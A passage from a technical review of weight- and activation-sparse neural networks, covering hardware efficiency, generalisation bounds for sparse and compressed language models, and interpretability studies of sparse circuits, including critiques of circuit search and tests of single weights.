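Another reason is that graphics processors have special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. These perform about 989 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's H100, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can skip scattered zeros. A sparse multiplication must therefore skip about 94% of the work to match the speed of a dense one, and Gao and colleagues found an advantage only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Some processors can also skip zeros in a fixed pattern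 of two in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

Training would still take a lot of compute and memory even if sparse multiplication were perfectly efficient. Choosing which weights to keep requires a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, and AdamW stores running averages for all of them. The matrices are also nearly dense early in training. Gao and colleagues think computing the full gradient only occasionally, as RigL does, might help. They expect sparse models to remain less efficient than dense ones even on specialised hardware, because moving individual weights takes more wiring than moving whole blocks.

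These figures seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who report that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times less training computation. But their estimate includes only the arithmetic on nonzero weights. Their sparsest models keep 1 weight in 16, which is close to the break-even point on an H100, so most of the theoretical saving might disappear in practice. They also trained for low loss, whereas Gao and colleagues accepted a higher loss in return for networks that are easier to interpret.

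The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a new version of the training code that runs about three times as fast and can use several processors at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a design by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer and loses less ability than a fully sparse model. About 2% of its weights are nonzero.

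Neither change nearly closes a gap of 100 to 1,000 times. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues also describe this as a challenge. The dense model in which Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix has about a thousand times that many weights.

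## Generalisation bounds for sparse neural networks

With 5,000 training cases, a ten-term scoring system has a useful generalisation bound because there are few enough such systems that none is likely to fit that many cases well by chance. A weight-sparse language model can have millions of nonzero weights, so there are vastly more possible models. Whether the bound is still useful depends on how short a description the trained network has and how many independent examples are available.

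### Description length

Suppose each network $h$ has a code of $L(h)$ bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights in structural risk minimisation, with each network as a class of its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

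This bound excludes no network. It gives a better guarantee to networks with shorter codes.

Sparse networks have short codes because the code can skip the zeros. Specifying the position of one nonzero weight among $N$ possible weights takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so listing the positions of all $k$ nonzero weights takes $k\log_2 N$ bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, so encoding the positions as a set takes only about $k\log_2(eN/k)$ bits.

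The table shows how many independent examples would bring the bound on the gap down to 0.5 and to 0.1 for a network with 1 million nonzero weights out of a possible 1 billion, each stored in 8 bits.

| Code | Total bits | Examples for 0.5 | Examples for 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, each position separately | 37.9 million | 53 million | 1.3 billion |
| Sparse, whole support at once | 19.4 million | 27 million | 670 million |
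| Dense, all 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 11 billion | 280 billion |

Even with no training errors, the sparse network needs more than 27 million independent examples before its risk bound falls below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. Sparsity has cut this requirement by a factor of about 400, but with the hospital's 5,000 cases the bound is still 37, and a risk cannot exceed 1. With 200,000 independent cases, a hospital could get a bound of 0.1 for a network with about 325 nonzero weights out of a possible 100,000.

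The size of the class depends on the width of the layers as well as the number of nonzeros. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of possible weights, which adds 2 bits per nonzero and raises the total from 19.4 to 21.4 million bits. The wider class contains every network in the narrower one, with the extra neurons left unconnected. The OpenAI team therefore enlarged the class when it widened its weight-sparse transformers without adding nonzeros, but width enters the bound only through a logarithm.

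When weights can take any real value, the size of a class of networks can be measured by its covering number, the smallest number of networks needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) derives covering numbers for networks with bounded weights and a limited number of nonzero weights. It also notes that a network with fewer nonzero weights than layers computes a constant, because at least one layer has only zero weights and its output therefore doesn't depend on the input.

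### The VC dimension of a sparse network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension $d(W, L)$ of a ReLU network with $W$ weights and offsets in $L$ layers satisfies

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \;\le\; d(W,L) \;\le\; C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. Missing connections do not count, so for a sparse network $W$ is essentially the number of nonzeros. But the upper bound covers one fixed pattern of connections, and *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that it needs adapting when the architecture can vary. As with sparse linear models, one can multiply the number of labellings by the number of supports.

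Suppose a network has 1 billion possible weights in ten layers of about 10,000 neurons, and training keeps 1 million of the weights, spread evenly across the layers. If the support (the set of nonzero weights) is fixed, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the VC dimension at about 150 million. Letting training choose the support adds about 11 million. The values of the weights therefore account for nearly all of the bound in this network, whereas choosing the variables mattered as much as fitting the coefficients in the ten-variable linear models.

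The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because a single weight can store many labels, one in each binary digit. The weight 0.1011, for example, holds the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1 for four cases. In the networks used to prove the lower bound, the first layer selects the weight for a given case, and the later layers read off the right digit. More layers can read more digits, so the VC dimension grows with depth.

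Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, and 8-bit weights could not store many labels. A class needs at least $2^V$ members to shatter $V$ points, so the 8-bit class has a VC dimension of at most 19.4 million. This is still far more than the roughly 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows an error rate of 100%. Because the upper and lower bounds nearly match, a better proof could not solve the problem in general. A useful guarantee must consider something else, such as the precision of the weights or how the trained network behaves on its data.

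### How activation sparsity can tighten a bound

Activation sparsity does not tighten bounds that count parameters, but Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, use it in a bound based on how sensitive predictions are to small changes in the weights. If such changes leave the predictions unchanged, the exact values of the weights matter less, and the bound can include a smaller penalty for them.

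If a neuron's weighted sum is strongly negative for a given input, the neuron stays at zero when the weights change slightly. An analysis of how such changes affect the network's output for that input can ignore the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In a layer with 1,000 neurons of which 900 are safely off, only 100 rows of the weight matrix matter. A different set of 900 neurons may be off for another input.

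The bound depends on how far the inactive neurons are from switching on, as well as on how many there are. Suppose four neurons have input sums of −0.6, −0.3, −0.01 and 0.2, scaled by the largest value the sums could take. The theory can count two neurons as inactive for any relative change in the weights of up to 0.3, but it can count three only for changes of up to 0.01. The largest change allowed for a given number $s$ of inactive neurons is called the "sparse local radius".

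For a network with $K$ hidden layers, the theorem has the form

$$R(h) \le \hat R_\gamma(h) + 2K \times (\text{share of cases with too small a radius}) + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{m}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of training cases that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin below $\gamma$. The last comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies random perturbations of the trained network and compares them with a prior, a distribution over networks that someone fixes without using the sample. The divergence KL measures how much the two distributions differ. With a bell-shaped prior, it grows with the squared distance of the trained weights from the prior's centre and with an effective width. For one hidden layer of $d$ neurons that reads $d_0$ inputs, the effective width is

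$$d_{\text{eff}} = \tfrac12\big[(d - s)\ln d + d_0\ln d_0\big].$$

With 1,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of a small image, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 6,070 if $s = 0$ and about 2,960 if $s = 900$. Ignoring 90% of the neurons therefore halves the effective width and lowers the last term by about 30%. The gain is limited because the formula still includes all the pixels. A larger $s$ also leaves more cases with too small a radius, so the analyst has to compromise.

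Muthukumar and Sulam tested the bound on MNIST. It was non-vacuous for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which has more weights than there were training images. They centred the prior on a network trained on 5% of the data and penalised the final network's distance from its starting point. With a prior centred on zero, the bound was close to 1. The result shows that a sparsity-aware bound can be informative for an overparameterised network, but it depended heavily on the choice of prior. The theorem has the advantage of covering the trained network itself, whereas many other bounds cover only a compressed copy.

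*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) applies activation sparsity to language models using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The complexity measure is $P\ln(eM/P)$, where $M$ is the size of the dictionary and $P$ is the number of features that are active anywhere in the data. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound became non-vacuous with about 50,000 text samples.

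However, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal freeze the language model and the autoencoder before using held-out text. A bound for a fixed model needs no capacity term, and they concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter. With 50,000 samples and 10,000 of 25,000 features active, their measure contributes about 0.44 of the loss range, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0055. They defend the looser bound because it links generalisation to the model's internal features. But the Hoeffding bound would also hold if those features were dense, so their bound is weak evidence that sparsity makes the model generalise.

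### An oracle inequality

An oracle inequality compares a learned model with the best one that somebody with perfect knowledge could have chosen from the class. Lederer (2022), in *Statistical Guarantees for Sparse Deep Learning*, proves one for networks with an L1 penalty. The method limits the absolute weights in every layer except the last to a sum of at most 1. It then minimises the squared error plus $r$ times $\|\Theta_{\text{last}}\|_1$, the corresponding sum for the last layer. If $r$ is large enough to outweigh the noise, then

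$$\text{err}(\hat\Theta) \le \min_\Theta\Big\{\text{err}(\Theta) + \frac{2r}{m}\,\|\Theta_{\text{last}}\|_1\Big\},$$

where err is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the noise-free outcomes. The first term on the right is an approximation error and the second is the price of learning from $m$ cases. With $L$ hidden layers, $N$ weights and one output, that price is proportional to

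$$\|\Theta_{\text{last}}\|_1\sqrt{\frac{L\,(\ln(mN))^3}{m}}.$$

Lederer concludes that the theory supports sparse networks that are wide and deep, since $N$ appears only in a logarithm and depth only under a square root. But the bound can depend on depth much more strongly through the norm of the last layer. A ReLU network can always meet the limit on its inner layers by shrinking them and enlarging the last layer to compensate. If the absolute weights in each of ten inner layers sum to 100, the last layer has to grow by a factor of $100^{10} = 10^{20}$. The guarantee is informative only if some network with a small norm fits the data well.

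The inequality does not include the number of nonzeros, for the same reason that bounds for the lasso do not. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum and uses a suitable $r$. Cross-validation is the natural way to choose $r$, but Lederer notes that there is no proof that it works.

### Compression bounds for language models

The description-length bound works with any short code, so researchers can compress a trained network and then apply the bound to the result. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed reducing the number of trained parameters or the precision of the weights. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ready-made compression programs produced the first non-vacuous bound for a network trained on ImageNet. The paper adds that such bounds hold for the compressed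 network but may fail for the original.

Language models posed an additional problem because the words of a text are not independent. Early bounds therefore treated each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful document-level bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

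Their own bound covers a more limited kind of generalisation. It asks how well the model would predict if each training token were drawn afresh after the same preceding text. For $D$ tokens, a vocabulary of size $V$ and a code of $L(h)$ bits, the gap is at most about

$$C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt2)\sqrt C, \qquad C = \frac{L(h)\ln 2}{D},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies. They obtained the code by quantisation, which rounds each weight to a few bits, and the loss this adds also enters the bound. In their example with 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms.) The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the guarantee is informative. The Pythia models they tested at 4 bits, with up to 12 billion parameters, were dense. The largest failed to quantise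 properly, and they left it out.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get shorter codes by describing how to train the model again:

1. A "student" model generates possible training batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, picks one of these batches so that the picks follow the teacher's distribution.
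3. The code records only which batch the teacher picked.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the code and the student's starting point can repeat the training and recover the student. Each step lengthens the code by roughly the divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions. When the two agree, the step adds almost nothing, because one of the first candidates will be suitable. The length of the code therefore depends on how much the student has to learn from the teacher, regardless of the number of weights.

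Qiu and colleagues calculated a code length of around 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The resulting bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. The code lengths were calculated without producing the codes, since encoding can take impractically long. The guarantee applies to the student model, not the teacher.

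Neither sparsity nor quantisation is responsible for these newest bounds. Sparsity could in principle do better. For 1 billion possible weights, 20 billion tokens, $V = 50{,}000$ and $\Sigma = 0.3$, the formula gives:

| Code | Bits per possible weight | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit quantisation without loss | 4 | 2.1 nats |
| Requential coding | about 1 | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, 8 bits each | 0.019 | 0.05 nats |

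A weight-sparse language model could therefore have a very tight bound on the gap between its training loss and its risk for single tokens. But the bound on the risk also includes the training loss. If keeping only 1 million weights raises the training loss by more than about 0.65 nats, the dense model has the smaller bound on the risk.

### Test error as sparsity rises

If capacity determined generalisation, pruning would reduce overfitting steadily until the network became too small to fit the real pattern. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found a more complicated curve. They trained image classifiers after changing 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels at random. They then repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Test accuracy went through four phases:

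- At low sparsity, it stayed about the same.
- Near the point where the network could only just fit all the training labels, it fell, although training accuracy was still high.
- At higher sparsity, it rose again, often above that of the dense network.
- At extreme sparsity, both training and test accuracy collapsed.

The pattern appeared with several architectures and even when the researchers removed weights at random. It resembles double descent in dense networks, where test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit the data and falls again beyond that size. Each pruned support is a subset of the one before, so the capacity of the class never increases as pruning continues, yet test accuracy falls and then recovers. This is consistent with the bounds, but capacity is a poor guide to which of two pruned networks will predict better.

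He et al. found that accuracy correlated more closely with the distance between the network's initial and final weights than with flatness, a common measure of how little the loss changes when the weights do. When they restored the pruned weights of a highly sparse network and continued training, the network soon overfitted.

Pruning can also improve generalisation through the extra training it involves, regardless of network size. Removing 20% of the remaining weights at a time takes ten rounds to get down to 11%, and each round includes more training. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of training from that of size by giving dense networks the same extra training. On standard image datasets, the dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. For VGG-16, the two were indistinguishable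 at every sparsity that left more than 1% of the weights.

With random label noise, however, extra training of the dense network did worse than pruning in 9 of 13 comparisons, by up to 34 percentage points. Pruned networks fitted the correctly labelled images much better than the mislabelled ones, while the dense networks fitted both almost equally well. Narrower dense networks showed a similar benefit, with test errors within about 2 percentage points of those of the best pruned networks. Jin and colleagues therefore attribute this part of the improvement to having fewer weights, with the sparse arrangement of those weights adding little.

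A smaller hypothesis class can still generalise badly. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove that removing more weights before training improves a network's generalisation bound, up to a threshold. But they also prove that at some high level of pruning, training can still reach almost zero loss by memorising noise, and the network then predicts no better than chance.

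### Capacity and overparameterised networks

Dense networks that generalise well on real labels can also fit a training set whose labels are entirely random. With ten equally common labels, a network that fits random labels makes no training errors but has an expected error of 90% on new data. A generalisation bound that depends only on the hypothesis class must also hold in this case, so it cannot explain why networks from the same class do well on real labels.

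Moderate pruning does not change the situation. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the double descent experiments, has about 11 million weights. Pruned to 10% of its weights, it still has 22 weights for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and at 8 bits per weight the description-length bound is about 10. Dense networks also generalise, so the pruned network's low test error probably has much the same cause as theirs.

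The results on requential coding suggest that training tends to find functions with short descriptions, even in a very large class. This differs from restricting the class beforehand, and a short code does not explain why training finds such functions. Smaller capacity helps explain why pruned networks resist wrong labels. It can also provide a real guarantee when a network is extremely sparse and the dataset is very large, but it is not a general explanation of why neural networks perform well on new data.

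## What has been found inside sparse networks

A language model with a million nonzero weights is too large for anyone to work through on paper, as a nurse can with a ten-term scoring system. Researchers who study sparse networks therefore take one simple behaviour at a time and search for its circuit, a small set of components that still reproduces the behaviour when they switch off the rest. If sparsity makes networks easier to understand, the circuits in sparse networks should be smaller and clearer than those in dense ones.

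### Measuring a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tests for their weight-sparse models of Python code. Each test has two possible next tokens, and the earlier code determines which is right. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list contains another list.

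The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

To find a small circuit, the researchers give each node a switch. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text, whatever the input, which researchers call mean ablation. Gradient descent then sets the switches to minimise

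$$\text{loss on the task} + c \times \text{number of nodes switched on}.$$

A switch, like a count of nonzero weights, has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Finally, it finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%, for the right token.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size as the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. When the researchers switched off only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

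Counting edges favours sparse models, because a model with mostly zero weights has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore follow directly from setting weights to zero. Gao and colleagues also describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. To check whether people could understand the circuits, they picked three that looked simple and spent about a day of researcher time on each.

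### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the test, the string follows an opening parenthesis, which forms a single token with the quotation mark. The circuit has to tell two such tokens apart and carry the difference to the end of the string.

Two neurons in the first layer do the first part. One is positive for both tokens and so detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

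An attention head in a later layer uses the outputs of these two neurons. An attention head computes a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token and a "query" for the current one. It then passes on an average of the values, giving most weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head selects the opening quotation mark and copies its type. A positive result makes a double mark more likely, and a negative result makes a single mark more likely.

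The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. The others matter for other text, where not every node keeps its simple meaning. Because there are only 41 edges, Gao and colleagues hoped people could find such circuits by following the weights, without first writing a test. They were less hopeful about the other two circuits they examined. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

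### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing lists uses an average as a substitute for counting. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so it computes roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

A second head compares this signal with a threshold and, if the signal is high enough, raises the probability of two closing brackets.

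Anyone who knows this mechanism can work out where it should fail. Here is an illustration with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Closing brackets predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| List within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Simple list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |
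| Long list within a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested the model with nothing switched off on both kinds of difficult input, and it made both errors. On longer lists, the errors followed the fall in the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers predicted the behaviour of the whole model on inputs that the search had not used. But it comes from one of the simplest-looking circuits, which they had simplified further by hand. For instance, they removed a later layer's repetition of part of the computation and rescaled the earlier signal to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without test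 cases.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The researchers regard this as a partial explanation.

### Capability and circuit size

A graph can plot each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size. Lower is better for both. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures.

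Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a network of fixed size shrinks its circuits but raises its loss, which moves the model along the frontier. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, which moves the frontier itself. A wider network has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible places to put them.

The second result does not fit the idea that smaller hypothesis classes are easier to understand. Widening a network enlarges the class, yet the circuits became smaller. Having few connections per neuron seems to help. Suppose ten neurons use the same concept. They need ten weights to read it from one channel, but 40 if it is spread across four. A tight limit on nonzero weights therefore favours representing each concept in a single channel.

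Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made circuits larger. Mild activation sparsity improved the frontier, but too much made it worse.

The ranking of models also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues tested replacing each node's activation with one of two fixed values. If a circuit still works after this change, a reader only has to explain whether each node is on or off, not how strongly it is active. The results were noisy, but among networks of the same size, the change generally harmed networks less when they had more nonzero weights. By this measure, less sparse models were easier to explain, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

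### When the search invents a circuit

In February 2026 Jacob Drori published a replication and critique of this work. Drori trained weight-sparse models on short English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

The result on size mostly held. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the sparse models' advantage on the pronoun tasks does not come only from having fewer edges.

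Drori then asked whether the circuits show what the full model computes. One test counted "is" as the correct next word after a male name and "when" after a female name, although neither word makes sense in the sentence. About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of these cases right, compared with about ten for the real pronoun task. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, so the circuit search must have assembled a new computation from existing parts.

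We can treat the search as a learning algorithm that picks from a very large class. A network with 10,000 nodes has about $3.6 \times 10^{87}$ sets of 30 nodes, and some of them may produce the desired output even if the full network never uses them that way.

Individual nodes also played different roles in the circuits than in the full model. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. Another node detected questions only after the search had switched off the other nodes. In a third case, the full model used an attention head to pick out the name in the sentence, but the circuit left out the nodes that control this choice. The circuit compensated by using only values near zero for every other word.

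The most damaging test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged ...", where the right word is "him". The examples for the search always paired a man with a woman, so matching the gender of the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right for 89% of these mixed pairs and for 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits had low error on the examples but gave almost no probability to the right word when both names had the same gender, so they did not follow the model's rule.

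A rescaling step in the network may cause part of the problem. When most nodes are off, the total activation shrinks and this step amplifies what remains, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than in the full model. Fixing the scale at its normal value made the circuits larger. In one model it also made them behave more like the full model on new sentences, but in a smaller model it had the opposite effect.

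The critique applies only partly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set inactive nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket-counting errors also provide a check on the full model, and many of Drori's circuits failed checks of this kind.

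Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the strictest available standard, causal scrubbing. Under this standard, the behaviour must stay the same when an irrelevant node's activation is replaced with any value it takes on ordinary text, which is harder to satisfy than replacing it with the average. The behaviour must also stay the same when two values that are supposed to mean the same thing are swapped.

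Drori concludes that the search is flawed, which leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand. To settle that, researchers would need a better measure of faithfulness, a search that satisfies it, and a new comparison of circuit sizes.

### Comparing circuits between models

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs, fixing between 0% and 90% of the weights at zero. They then asked whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero use the same circuit to solve the task.

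One way to compare the circuits is to list the ten attention heads with the most connections in each, then divide the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.666, about what two lists would have if they shared eight of their ten heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke these ties in order of head number. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028 with the same circuits and scores.

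The two models' groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance, so there is little evidence that the models share a circuit.

Relative circuit sizes were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked models by circuit size after a final stage of training that began from different starting points, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. But stable sizes do not show that an extraction finds the same components each time, so even a reliable 16-fold difference would not show whether the circuits are faithful.

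The circuits did contain some information about the models. Circuits for proofs that combine two rules included some nodes that were in neither rule's own circuit. Switching these nodes off in the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they scored its parts and broke ties, and how much overlap to expect by chance.

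### Single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test sparse models without using task circuits. They take one nonzero weight at a time and check whether a short description can predict when it matters. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs, each a guess at what these places have in common. For one weight in the Python model, the best program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

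To score a description $f$, they measure the model's loss under four conditions. Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ be the loss of the intact model and $\ell_{\text{none}}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. For $\ell_f$ they restore the weight only where the description holds, and for $\ell_{\neg f}$ only where it does not. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{none}} - \ell_f}{\ell_{\text{none}} - \ell_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{\ell_{\text{none}} - \ell_{\neg f}}{\ell_{\text{none}} - \ell_{\text{full}}},$$

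and the score is the smaller of recovery and $1 - \text{inverse}$. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where the description holds brings the loss to 2.0001, and restoring it everywhere else brings it only to 2.0008, then recovery is 0.9, inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

A weight passes with a score of at least 0.75, provided the description covers no more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new samples of text, and the average must be reliably high. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

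| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, a range that matches none of these columns.)

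The strict test widened the gap between sparse and dense models, because many descriptions of dense weights worked only on particular samples. The ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

This evidence avoids Drori's main objection because it comes from searching for descriptions and testing them on new text, not from searching for a combination of nodes that solves a task. The comparison with dense models is still not quite even, because their individual weights rarely affected the loss enough to measure well. A single weight may therefore be the wrong unit for explaining a dense network.

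In the sparse models, about 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of their roles may depend on grammar or distant context, which the short programs cannot easily express. A weight that passes has a description of when it matters, but the test does not show what the weight does then. These descriptions can be quite specific. For example, among nine weights leading into one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

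### Neurons under activation sparsity

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues limits activations instead of weights, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer to be active at a time. To measure how easy the neurons are to describe, the researchers sampled 100 of them and showed a language model the passages that activated each one most strongly. The language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Ten of the 20 did, so random guesses would score 0.5.

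| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The second row shows that width alone does not explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from the test itself. On average, a neuron in the sparse model is active on about 1 token in 1,000, and such rare activity may be easier to describe in a sentence than activity on a large share of text.

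The researchers also extracted circuits for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when all others were set to zero. Some responded to single words, one responded to hunger, and others promoted verbs such as "eat". Strongly reversing the hunger neuron's activation made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. For 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

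These circuits are small enough to read, but each explains only one prediction. The method also adds neurons one at a time until the output is right, so it could exploit the same freedom as the search that Drori criticised. The description scores are better evidence because they come from randomly chosen neurons in the full model.

Activation sparsity leaves the number of free parameters unchanged, so the high score does not depend on a smaller hypothesis class. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. That would explain why single neurons in dense models are hard to describe.

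### Networks pruned after training

Most of the evidence so far suggests that deleting weights from an existing network does not make it easier to understand. If it did, pruning would be a useful alternative to training a weight-sparse model, which takes much more compute.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used pictures in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, objects and scenes. For each unit, they compared the region where the unit was most active with the region showing a concept. They counted the unit as interpretable if the overlap of the two regions was more than 5% of their combined area.

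The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then declined along with accuracy. Until then, pruning had therefore removed weights that mattered neither for accuracy nor for this measure of interpretability. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the initially interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept.

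Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report some benefit from light pruning. They pruned a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, and mapped the pixels that mattered most for its predictions. Removing 10 to 20% of the weights made the maps more concentrated. For the class "parachute", they also extracted the visual patterns the network relied on. From 30% pruning onwards, these patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and backgrounds, although accuracy hardly changed even at 70%. The study did not compare the pruned networks with a dense network that received the same extra training.

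*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows why a pruned network should be compared with a dense one that has had the same further training. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer that classifies images, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. Zhang also gave a dense copy the same further training. This training alone changed most measures of single neurons, learned features and pixel maps at least as much as removing 70% of the weights did.

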